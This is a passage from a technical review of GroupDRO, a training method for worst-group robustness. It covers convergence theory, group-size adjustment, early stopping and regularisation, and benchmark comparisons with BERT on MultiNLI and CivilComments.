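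Zhang and colleagues object that the proof behind these faster rates mishandles a dependency. The groups drawn early in training affect the parameters, and therefore the later losses. They use a different bandit method that allows for this, and obtain m log m/ε² with one example per step. They don't dispute the size of the possible saving, which is about a factor of m. That is modest with the four or six groups usual in text datasets, but would matter more with hundreds.

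*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of examples vary from step to step. One motivating case is content moderation, where the number of comments that human reviewers can label changes over time. When r examples are available, the algorithm picks one group according to the weights and r − 1 others at random, then draws one example from each. For a constant r, the error after t steps is of order √(m log m/(rt)), and the algorithm doesn't need to know the number of steps in advance.

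These methods assume that fresh examples from any group are always available, which is not true of a rare group in a finished dataset. Zhang and colleagues also studied groups with fixed and unequal supplies of examples. Their simpler method draws from each group in proportion to its supply, and the error bound for each group is inversely proportional to the group's size. If the method used each MultiNLI training example once, the bound for the smallest group would be 44 times that for the largest. Their second method takes fewer steps but uses larger batches from the large groups, and the ratio falls to about 6.

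### A first guarantee without convexity

All of those results assume a convex loss. For non-convex problems, theory has usually guaranteed only that training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This guarantee can be worthless even for a single artificial neuron. A neuron with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, may output zero for every training example, and its gradient is then zero however bad its predictions are.

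Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, give the first efficient algorithm with a stronger guarantee for a non-convex GroupDRO problem. They train a single neuron with squared loss on known groups, whose labels may contain arbitrary errors. On the mixture of groups that is worst for the best possible neuron, the trained neuron's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. The proof requires the inputs in every group to be well spread in all directions and rarely extreme.

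A constant multiple is a weak guarantee, but no efficient algorithm can match the best neuron exactly in this setting, even with a single group. The constant in the proof is above 10,000 for a ReLU neuron with normally distributed inputs, though Cao and colleagues did not try to reduce it and expect that others could. The result shows that a GroupDRO guarantee does not require convexity, but it covers only a single neuron, not a model with many layers such as BERT.

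They also tried their rule for updating group weights on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with each source of pretraining text as a group. The rule penalises uneven weights and extends each weight's latest change slightly further before using it. After training on 92.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), average accuracy on eleven tasks was 49.9%, compared with 48.9% for an existing rule. About two-thirds of the gain came from one question-answering task, BoolQ. The experiment measured average performance across tasks rather than worst-group accuracy, so it provides little evidence about spurious correlations.

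### Adjusting for group size

The basic algorithm looks only at training losses, but a small group's training loss is often a poor guide to its loss on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose a group adjustment, which adds a larger constant to the loss of a smaller group:

minimise over θ: max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g]

The added term roughly estimates the group's generalisation gap. Its form comes from statistical bounds in which the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The user chooses the constant C by comparing results on validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5.

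The smallest group in MultiNLI, entailment with negation, has an n_g of 1,521, so its adjustment is C/39, or 0.026 × C. The largest, entailment without negation, has an n_g of 67,376 and an adjustment of about 0.004 × C. With C = 5, the adjustments are 0.128 and 0.019, so the small group would count as the worse of the two until its training loss was about 0.11 below the large group's.

The adjustment does not depend on θ, so it has no gradient and cannot change the direction of any single group's update. It affects training only through the group weights, because the adjusted loss replaces the loss in line 3. In ERM it would have no effect, because adding a constant to an average loss does not change which model minimises it.

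Sagawa and colleagues tested the adjustment on image models trained with a strong penalty on large parameter values. This penalty had not helped BERT, and they did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had only 56 examples, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On a set of celebrity photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. The smallest group there had 1,387 examples, close to the 1,521 in MultiNLI's smallest group, so a large gain on MultiNLI seems unlikely. Too large a C can also favour the small groups at the expense of the large ones, as C = 4 did on the bird photographs.

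### Training a text model in practice

For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues started from the standard pretrained BERT and used AdamW with batches of 32 examples. The learning rate (η_θ) began at 0.00002 and fell steadily during training. They tuned learning rates for ERM and reused them for GroupDRO. This is a reasonable starting point because, with equal weights, the GroupDRO objective is the mean of the group losses and has a similar scale to the ERM loss. Reusing the rates also meant that GroupDRO gained no advantage from extra learning-rate tuning. Training lasted three epochs (passes through the data), or about 19,000 batches.

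Small batches often contain no examples from a rare group. An ordinary random batch of 32 from MultiNLI has a 79% chance of containing no entailment example with a negation word. If the code records a missing group's loss as zero, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(0) = 1, and rescaling then reduces the group's share. In the numerical trace, leaving the third group out of the first batch would lower its weight from 0.250 to 0.242, although its loss is the highest. If the group were missing from 79% of batches, its loss of 1.5 would add only about 0.32 per step on average to its running total, less than the 0.9 added by a group that was always present, so the worst group would end up with little weight because it was rare.

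Group-balanced sampling largely prevents this by giving all groups the same chance of selection. A batch of 32 then contains about five examples from each of the six groups, with a 0.3% chance of missing a particular group. The command that Sagawa and colleagues published for MultiNLI turns on balanced sampling and sets the group adjustment to zero. A later PyTorch implementation, *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO*, does not run without balanced sampling. It updates all the weights from the average group losses in each batch and gives zero weight to any group with no training examples.

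Batch size still matters with balanced sampling. A batch of eight would contain no examples from a given group 23% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues used 32 instead of their software's default of eight because it made training less noisy and slightly improved worst-group accuracy. But they saw the same benefits for ERM, so better group coverage cannot be the whole explanation.

Another way to handle missing groups and noisy estimates is to keep a running average of each group's loss. For example, the code can combine 90% of the old average with 10% of the latest batch loss, and leave the average unchanged when the group is absent. This makes the weights react more slowly, because if a group's loss fell from 1.5 to 0.3, its running average would still be 0.72 after ten more batches. The weights already respond to accumulated losses, so heavy averaging adds a second delay to the one shown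 in the trace.

The step size η_q controls how quickly the weights respond to differences in loss between groups. If it is very large, almost all the weight goes to whichever group looks worst, which causes the instability described above. If it is close to zero, the weights stay nearly equal and the method becomes ordinary group-balanced training. With η_q = 0.00001, a group whose loss was 0.6 higher than another's in all 19,000 batches would finish with only 12% more weight. At 0.1, the same difference in loss would multiply the ratio of their weights by 20 in fifty batches. Fixed step sizes are common, but Soma and colleagues report that decreasing ones make their own algorithm more stable and often work better.

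Sagawa and colleagues found that the run times of GroupDRO and SGD differed by less than 5% for the same number of epochs. The difference is small because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time in both. The 5% figure excludes the work of labelling the groups and any extra training runs needed to choose η_q or C.

Balanced sampling also gives the network far more opportunity to memorise the rare examples, which is one reason to stop training early. If an epoch keeps its usual number of draws, each of the 1,521 entailments with a negation word appears about 23 times per epoch, or 68 times in three epochs. Each example in the largest group appears about 1.5 times over the same three epochs.

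## Why does GroupDRO need early stopping or other regularisation?

A large network can eventually fit almost every training example, and GroupDRO then has almost nothing left to correct. No loss is negative, so the average training loss is at least (n_g/n) L_g(θ) for every group g. Rearranging gives

L_g(θ) ≤ (n/n_g) × average training loss

A model with zero average training loss also has zero loss on every group, so it is optimal for both ERM and GroupDRO. Sagawa and colleagues met this problem when they applied GroupDRO to overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every training example, including by memorising it. In MultiNLI, for example, the smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so its loss is at most 136 times the average. Once ERM has brought the average down to 0.00001, no group can have a loss above 0.0014.

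Changing the group weights makes little difference once every group's training loss is near zero. The gradient of the log loss shrinks along with the loss, so even a group with all the weight contributes almost no gradient.

The problem then is the generalisation gap, the difference between a group's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A network that has memorised 1,521 entailments with a negation word has a low training loss on them, but it may still label a new one "contradiction". The worst-group objective contains only the training loss, so a smaller gap does not lower it. The group adjustment only adds a constant for each group, so the objective is still the same for any two networks that fully fit the training data.

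### Twenty epochs against three

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with both methods, for 20 epochs and for three. Both methods used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but no penalty on large parameter values. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Epochs | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
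|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ERM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| 20 | GroupDRO | 99.3 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| 3 | ERM | 91.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| 3 | GroupDRO | 86.1 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

After three epochs, GroupDRO leads by 11.7 points on the worst group, but its average accuracy is 1.4 points lower. After 20 epochs, its lead on the worst group is 0.7 points, well within the sampling error of about 1.5 points on each figure.

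Stopping early did almost nothing for ERM, whose worst-group test accuracy was 66.0% instead of 65.7%. Early stopping is therefore not a remedy for the shortcut by itself. It leaves the network unable to fit everything, so that the objective determines which errors remain. ERM accepts errors in the worst group, where its training accuracy is 12.9 points below its average. GroupDRO gives up 5.4 points of average training accuracy and gains 4.7 on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy also carries over much better to new data, with a drop of 5.6 points between training and test instead of 32.6. (The worst group in training need not be the worst group in testing.)

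The drop in worst-group accuracy does not show up in average accuracy. GroupDRO's average test accuracy is 0.6 points higher after 20 epochs than after three, but its worst-group accuracy is 11.3 points lower. Choosing a stopping point by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation data and enough examples from rare groups to compare epochs. The MultiNLI validation set contains only about 600 entailments with a negation word. An accuracy of 78% on 600 examples has a standard error of 1.7 points, so small differences between epochs mean little. In image experiments with far scarcer data, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable.

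Twenty epochs is much longer than usual for BERT. Its developers suggested about three, and practitioners normally stop after a few because average accuracy levels off quickly. Standard training for text therefore already includes the regularisation that GroupDRO needs, whereas researchers commonly train image models until they fit the training data completely. Recent work on text still follows this practice. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which audits how safety filters treat dialects, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with GroupDRO for three epochs. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which includes tests on MultiNLI and CivilComments, describes GroupDRO with early stopping as the most competitive variant of the method.

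### Weight penalties

Another way to stop a network from fitting every training example is to penalise large parameter values, by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the loss. This works well for GroupDRO on images. For the celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the rarest group. ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% with the usual λ of 0.0001. With λ = 0.1, ERM's accuracy fell to 37.8% and GroupDRO's rose to 86.7%.

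The same remedy did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. They don't explain why, but the optimiser may be part of the reason. AdamW applies the penalty by shrinking every parameter by a fraction η_θλ at each step. If nothing else changed the parameters, three epochs with a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.00002 to zero would shrink them by only 0.2% in total with a λ of 0.01, and by 85% with a λ of 10. Shrinkage also moves parameters towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so a penalty strong enough to prevent memorisation may destroy much of what BERT learned in pretraining.

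Idrissi and colleagues tuned the learning rate, penalty, batch size and stopping time together. Their best GroupDRO setting on MultiNLI used a λ of just 0.001 and stopped after five or six of the seven epochs. The best length of training depends on the other settings, so three epochs is not a general rule.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be easier

The vanishing loss explains why GroupDRO cannot distinguish between networks that fit all the training data, but not why training should end at one that relies on the shortcut. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, a network could classify every comment correctly by following the shortcut rule and memorising the 100 comments it gets wrong, or by following the content rule and memorising the 150 that rule gets wrong. Both solutions have zero training loss in every group, but the first requires memorising 50 fewer comments.

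In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) formalised this intuition in a theorem about logistic regression. In their model, the label y and the spurious attribute a are each either +1 or −1. The classifier receives a core feature, equal to y plus a lot of noise, and a spurious feature, equal to a plus very little noise. It also receives N pure-noise features, where N is large.

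The noise features make memorisation possible. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. Training can therefore correct the classifier's answer on one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weight vector. Each correction hardly affects the answers on other examples, but it makes the weight vector longer.

Length matters because of how gradient descent behaves. Many weight vectors classify all the training examples correctly, and unregularised training approaches the direction of the shortest one that does so by a fixed margin. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compare two kinds of solution:

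- If the classifier ignores the core feature, it can fit the data with a squared length of at most γ₁² + γ₂n_min/σ².
- If it ignores the spurious feature, it needs a squared length of at least γ₃n/σ².

Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of examples, σ² measures the size of the noise vectors, and the γs are constants. The shortcut solution has to memorise only the minority examples, while the core solution has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set because the core feature is noisy in every group. When minority examples are rare enough, the shortcut solution is shorter and training favours it.

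The theorem covers all solutions, including those that use both features. If at most one in 2,001 examples is from a minority group and there are enough noise features, the trained classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of new examples in its worst group. Without the noise features, the classifier cannot memorise, and reweighting keeps the worst-group error below a quarter. The required imbalance is extreme, but simulations with 3,000 examples and a 10% minority showed the same pattern. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest models. When all groups were the same size, the largest models did better than the small ones.

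MultiNLI fits this theory only loosely. Its two minority groups together contain 3,513 examples, few enough to memorise. However, negation words are too rare to replace using the premise, so BERT must learn core features as well. A network can also rely on the shortcut and still have learned the core features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that training on MultiNLI makes these features easier to recover from the network's internal representations.

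### Why weights lose their effect

When a linear classifier can separate the training data, even a very large fixed weight on the minority groups eventually makes no difference, so upweighting them is not enough to prevent the shortcut solution.

Suppose two training examples with opposite labels lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and the one at +1 has 100 times the weight. The classifier computes a score w(x − c), where c is the boundary between the two labels and w is the steepness. For an example on the correct side of the boundary, the log loss is roughly exp(−w × distance from the boundary). For a given w, the weighted loss is lowest when c is about −2.3/w, where 2.3 is half the natural logarithm of 100. The heavier example therefore gets more room, but the extra room shrinks as w grows. The boundary is at −0.46 when w = 5 and at −0.05 when w = 50.

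Training keeps increasing w, because a steeper classifier always has a lower loss on data that it already separates. The boundary therefore approaches the midpoint for any positive weights. In more dimensions, GroupDRO and ERM both approach the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the greatest distance to the nearest training example.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) emphasises that this result depends on the shape of the loss. The log loss falls exponentially, so multiplying it by 100 has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by a fixed amount, which matters less and less as the scores grow. If the loss instead fell as one divided by the margin, the boundary in the example would stay at −0.82 however large w became.

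GroupDRO can converge to the same classifier as ERM, even though it changes its weights during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that any method that reweights examples leads to the same maximum-margin classifier, provided that the weights settle at values above zero. The reason is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one total fits every label exactly, so the weights can change only the path training takes to it. In a small test on six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

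Zhai and colleagues extended the squared-loss result to very wide neural networks and showed that weak regularisation does not change it. If a network trained with a penalty still reaches a training loss below a small value ε, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalised ERM network by an amount of order √ε. To change the outcome, regularisation must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, as it did in the three-epoch runs on MultiNLI. The proofs assume unlimited training time and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Fine-tuned BERT satisfies neither assumption, so the theory makes the 20-epoch result less surprising but does not predict it.

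### Why the weights matter early on

Loss weights can have a large effect before training ends. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four imbalanced classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40, to separate common from rare classes by step 150, and to tell the two rare classes apart only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned these distinctions more evenly, and much of the improvement had come by step 70.

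In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order of learning but not the end point. Under ERM, rare distinctions take roughly √R times as long to learn as common ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes, and suitable weights remove the difference. The groups in this model are classes rather than combinations of a label and a spurious attribute, so the analysis covers only part of GroupDRO's problem. It does explain how a method that helps in the third epoch can stop helping by the twentieth.

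### Subsampling needs less regularisation

Discarding examples, unlike weighting them, changes how much each solution has to memorise. Cutting every group in the 1,000-comment example to 50 comments leaves 200, of which the shortcut rule still misclassifies 100 and the content rule only 30. The content rule now requires less memorisation for a perfect fit, so subsampling should keep working when training continues for a long time.

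Idrissi and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI, CivilComments and two image datasets. They compared each method's best worst-group accuracy with its best result under weak regularisation, meaning no early stopping and the smallest weight penalty in their search. The average losses over the four datasets were:

| Method | Loss of worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reweighting groups | 12.0 points |
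| GroupDRO | 10.3 points |
| ERM | 9.4 points |
| Subsampling groups | 1.5 points |

Subsampling behaved as expected, but ERM lost almost as much as GroupDRO, although it has no group weights that could fade. Part of the 10.3 points must therefore reflect the general benefit of using group labels to choose a good checkpoint and penalty. The averages also combine text and images, so they don't show how much regularisation matters for BERT.

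Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping makes balanced sampling somewhat similar to subsampling. In a short run, the model trains on every minority example but only some of the majority ones. With balanced sampling on MultiNLI, it would train on about 40% of the largest group in the first epoch and 78% over three epochs.

Balanced sampling also repeats rare examples many times, which can harm text classifiers. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments without early stopping and sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, and giving toxic comments a larger weight in the loss had much the same effect. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the less common toxic comments. Relative to non-toxic comments, the model saw these about eight times as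 often as it would have under ordinary sampling. The best method they tested discarded non-toxic comments until they outnumbered toxic ones by three to one, then balanced the rest by sampling. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. None of the methods they compared used GroupDRO.

### Larger models and fewer trainable parameters

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ERM to train BERT models of different sizes on MultiNLI until they fitted nearly all the training data. Larger pretrained models had better worst-group accuracy, although they might be expected to do worse if memorisation is the problem. Size made little difference for models that started from random parameters. This ERM result does not contradict the finding of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues that size hurt models trained with reweighting. It suggests that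 pretraining makes core features easier to use, an effect the theory omits because it treats the core feature as fixed and noisy.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger BERT models did better on MultiNLI, though none of the five sizes they tested fitted its training set perfectly, even without early stopping. BERT-Base, the standard size, reached an average training loss of about 0.01. By the bound at the start of this section, the loss in the smallest group could still be as high as 1.36, which is worse than guessing evenly among three labels. GroupDRO may therefore still have something to correct when the average loss is low. On CivilComments, however, the average fell to about 0.001 and the smallest group is a larger share of the data, so no group's loss could exceed about 0.02.

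Recent results do not settle how much regularisation GroupDRO needs in larger language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on a structured prediction task, in which each output has several linked parts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard GroupDRO improved results for the 70-billion-parameter model but lowered the main score by an average of 1.9 points for three smaller models. The paper attributes the lower scores to noisy weight updates and to weight spread over too many groups, not to memorisation. The task also did not test for spurious correlations.

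Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters and keeps most of a pretrained network fixed, is another possible form of regularisation. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) improved worst-group accuracy on five benchmarks by training less than 0.01% of a model's parameters, but it used image-text models and a different method from GroupDRO. For a text classifier, the simplest case is to train only the final layer. On BERT-Base with three labels, that layer has 2,307 parameters, far too few to memorise 206,175 arbitrary examples, so group weights should keep their effect. This advantage disappears if the network has already been fine-tuned on the same examples, because its features may then separate them almost perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights for last-layer training.

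## Does GroupDRO beat ordinary training and data balancing on text?

GroupDRO reaches a much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on the two standard text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It also beats data balancing on MultiNLI, but not on CivilComments. Data balancing, by reweighting or subsampling, is a harder test than ERM because it uses the same group labels as GroupDRO. If GroupDRO beats it, the likely reason is that GroupDRO adjusts its weights in response to the losses during training.

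Comparing scores across studies is risky, partly because the choice of pretrained network affects them so much. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran about 20 methods on twelve datasets. With ERM on CivilComments, they measured a worst-group accuracy of 66.2% for BERT and 59.6% for the smaller DistilBERT. That gap is larger than most of the differences between GroupDRO and competing methods.

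### A clear lead on MultiNLI

Three teams have compared the methods on MultiNLI with groups based on label and negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Reweighting, by sampling groups equally | 64.8 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Reweighting, by weights in the loss | – | – | 68.8 |
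| Subsampling | – | 68.9 | – |
| GroupDRO | 77.7 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained each model for up to three epochs and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Reweighting did slightly worse than ERM, and they suspect that it gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little. However, they had chosen the learning rate for ERM, and reweighting may need a different one.

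For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size, and trained five models with each combination for seven epochs. The five runs differed in the order of the data, the examples that subsampling kept, and the starting values of the final layer. They again used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose which combination and epoch to report.

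GroupDRO beat reweighting by 8.4 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for GroupDRO and 1.0 for reweighting. The lead did not depend on one lucky combination of settings, since GroupDRO's fifth-best settings still scored 76.4% and no settings for reweighting or subsampling reached 70%. The researchers fixed η_q, the step size for the group weights, at 0.1 without tuning it.

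The best learning rate for reweighting was 0.00001, the lowest value in the search, so an even lower one might have worked better. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings per method and reran the best with three seeds. Sampling the groups equally came within 3.7 points of GroupDRO, although its average accuracy was only 77.2%, compared with 81.1% for GroupDRO. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, to estimate the best each method could do. This inflates every method's results, probably those of unstable methods most.

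GroupDRO's score varies by two points across the three studies and equal sampling's varies by 7.5, so the size of GroupDRO's lead depends mostly on how well equal sampling does.

The result depends on the negation labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them and used the three classes as groups, GroupDRO scored 64.1%, slightly below ERM's 66.4% in the same setting. This makes sense, because the classes in MultiNLI are already the same size.

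### Is balancing too blunt for a rare shortcut?

Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing generally works as well as GroupDRO, and they conjecture why MultiNLI is an exception. Few of its hypotheses contain a negation word, so the shortcut is mild and a classifier needs other features anyway. Balancing completely removes the link between negation and the label, but subsampling discards most of the data to do so, and reweighting has a similar effect in a short run. They suggest that GroupDRO can penalise the shortcut more flexibly.

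They support this with one example, which they describe as hand-picked. In the premise, the narrator examines some coffee cups while remembering who had brought Cynthia her coffee. In the hypothesis, the narrator has forgotten who prepared it. The GroupDRO model correctly answered "contradiction", while the reweighted and subsampled models answered "neutral". The hypothesis contains none of the four negation words, so the example comes from a majority group. The example fits the idea that balancing makes the model lose other useful features, but one sentence pair can't show that this happens often.

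The argument about lost data is plausible for subsampling, which cuts every group to 1,521 examples and leaves 9,126 in total, about 4% of the training set. The argument is less convincing for reweighting. The best reweighted model trained for about two epochs, long enough to draw roughly 64% of the largest group at least once, while subsampling keeps only 2% of that group. Yet the reweighted model scored only 0.7 points higher than the subsampled one.

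The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues are more direct evidence against this part of the conjecture. Like the reweighted model, their GroupDRO model drew the groups equally often and trained for at most three epochs, so it had about as many opportunities to learn from different majority examples. It still scored 12.9 points higher than the reweighted model. A shortage of majority examples can't explain that difference, so the most likely cause is the changing weights.

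Milder fixed weights indirectly test whether full balancing is too strong. Weighting the loss by the inverse of group size makes each example in the smallest MultiNLI group count 44 times as much as one in the largest. Yang and colleagues measured 68.8% with these weights. Using the inverse square root of group size reduces the ratio to about 7 and gave 69.5%. Class-balanced loss (CBLoss) assumes that each additional example in a group adds less new information than the one before. Its ratio is also about 7 with a common setting, and it scored 72.2%.

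These figures slightly support the conjecture. CBLoss closed up to 3.4 points of the 7.2-point gap between ordinary loss weights and GroupDRO, and its average accuracy of 80.6% was close to ERM's. But the square-root weights were similarly mild and gained almost nothing. Both methods set their weights from group sizes alone, so neither can adjust if two groups of similar size differ in difficulty.

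Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that balancing might work only when the spurious correlation covers a large majority of the data. CivilComments seems to be a counterexample, because balancing does well there even though the correlation is at least as mild as in MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a correlation by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when label and attribute are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Computed from the training counts, it is about 0.67 for the bird photographs, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for the four coarse groups of CivilComments. One could test the conjecture directly by varying how many MultiNLI hypotheses contain a negation word while keeping the link between negation and label fixed.

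### No lead on CivilComments

The table again gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first column comes from the baseline experiments published with the WILDS version of the dataset. Those experiments used DistilBERT and five seeds.

| Method | WILDS baselines | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Sampling classes equally | 69.2 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
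| GroupDRO with classes as groups | 69.1 | – | 61.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | 66.2 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| Subsampling groups | – | 71.8 | – |
| GroupDRO with label and identity groups | 70.0 | 69.9 | 70.6 |

The identity groups differ between columns. The WILDS experiments split each class by whether a comment mentions Black people. Idrissi and colleagues trained GroupDRO on the four coarse groups, and Yang and colleagues used all sixteen identity-label pairs.

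On CivilComments, GroupDRO scored about two points below reweighting and subsampling in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, who found no significant difference among the three methods. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, it ranked first of all the methods on MultiNLI but ninth on CivilComments, below both kinds of reweighting. The top score on CivilComments was 73.7%, for LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of examples.

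The WILDS experiments are the only ones in which GroupDRO beat reweighting with identical groups, by 70.0% to 66.2%. Sampling the two classes equally, though, scored 69.2% without identity labels. The researchers had added the Black attribute because, among non-toxic comments, those that mention Black people had the lowest accuracy. The new groups slightly improved accuracy on comments about Black people but worsened it on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Training GroupDRO on 512 groups, one for every combination of class and identities, gave similar results.

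### How much of the gain comes from class imbalance?

In the WILDS experiments, balancing the classes accounts for 13.2 of the 14.0 points between ERM and the best GroupDRO model. Toxic comments are scarce, so any method that gives them more weight will raise the lowest scores. GroupDRO can therefore make a large gain on a toxicity benchmark even if it does little to reduce the classifier's reliance on identity words.

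Class balancing accounts for a smaller share of the gain in the other two studies. Idrissi and colleagues found that sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points over ERM, and sampling the groups equally added another 4.5. Yang and colleagues found no benefit from balancing the classes, which scored 61.0% compared with 63.2% for ERM when they chose the settings for both without identity labels.

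A difference in the data may explain part of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues' test set has 71,854 entries, exactly the sum of the sixteen group counts in the WILDS test set, so it evidently omits comments that mention no identity and counts each remaining comment once for every identity it mentions. About 18% of its entries are toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so there is less class imbalance to correct. If the training set was built the same way, balancing the classes may mainly have made the model flag more harmless comments about the identities that people attack most often.

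Yang and colleagues used the identity labels to choose a model as well as to train it. With those labels, GroupDRO scored 9.1 points higher than with classes as groups. But choosing when to stop by worst-class accuracy, instead of test worst-group accuracy, lowered scores on CivilComments by an average of 3.2 points across the methods they tried. Using the identity labels in training therefore probably added closer to six points than nine.

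Another of their measurements suggests that much of GroupDRO's gain on CivilComments comes from a shift in the boundary between "toxic" and "non-toxic". The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one, and it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a comment. On CivilComments it was 90.0% for ERM and 88.8% for GroupDRO, so GroupDRO did not separate toxic from non-toxic comments any better overall. Lowering ERM's threshold might give some of the same improvement without retraining, although the overall AUROC doesn't show what would happen within each identity.

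The lowest group accuracy can also reflect missed abuse rather than the false alarms about harmless comments that motivate the benchmark. When the WILDS researchers trained GroupDRO on the two classes, the group with the lowest average accuracy was toxic comments that mention Christians, at 69.2%. Only 9.4% of the test comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 31.5% of those that mention Black people, so a model could learn to treat the word "Christian" as weak evidence that a comment is harmless and "Black" as evidence that it is toxic.

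### Newer methods and copied baselines

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* introduces SCER, a method that adds a penalty to GroupDRO's loss. SCER averages the network's internal representations within each group. The difference between the averages for groups with the same label but different attributes gives a "spurious direction", and the difference for groups with the same attribute but different labels gives a "core direction". The penalty increases when the final layer relies more on the spurious direction and decreases when it relies more on the core one.

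The paper reports that SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy on both text datasets, with 76.8% on MultiNLI, 0.8 points above GroupDRO, and 74.0% on CivilComments, 0.7 points above equal sampling. However, the main comparison takes its figures for ERM, GroupDRO, LISA and equal sampling from Yang and colleagues (2023), so the compared models may differ in software, tuning and random seeds as well as in method.

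A second comparison in the paper shows larger gains for SCER, which scores 77.9% on MultiNLI against 73.5% for GroupDRO with early stopping. The paper copied the GroupDRO figure from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. But the GroupDRO model of Idrissi and colleagues reached 78.0%. Published GroupDRO scores on MultiNLI therefore span 4.5 points, and SCER's 4.4-point lead depends on comparing it with the lowest.

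SCER with its penalty switched off is GroupDRO, so the most useful control would be to run it that way, in the same code and with the same amount of tuning. The researchers report this comparison for images but not for text. They did train two other recent methods on MultiNLI: PDE, which expands the training set in stages, and ElRep, which penalises large internal representations. PDE scored 65.8% on the worst group and ElRep scored 66.8%, but both averaged only about 69% overall. That is 12 points below ERM's average, which suggests that neither method was well tuned for the dataset.

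### Four groups or sixteen?

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, SCER scores 74.0% on CivilComments with sixteen groups and 82.9% with four. The GroupDRO scores, which the paper copies from other work, show a similar gap, with 70.6% for sixteen groups and 80.4% for four. The four-group experiments also train on the full dataset, so the change in grouping may not explain the whole difference, but it does make scoring well much easier.

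The WILDS results show why. For GroupDRO trained on the two classes, accuracy on non-toxic comments ranged from 72.2% to 92.6%, depending on the identity mentioned. The coarse version combines all eight identities into a single non-toxic group. Weighting each identity by its number of test comments puts this group's accuracy at about 86%, well above the 72.2% for the worst identity. The same calculation for toxic comments gives about 75%, while the lowest accuracy for any one identity is 69.2%.

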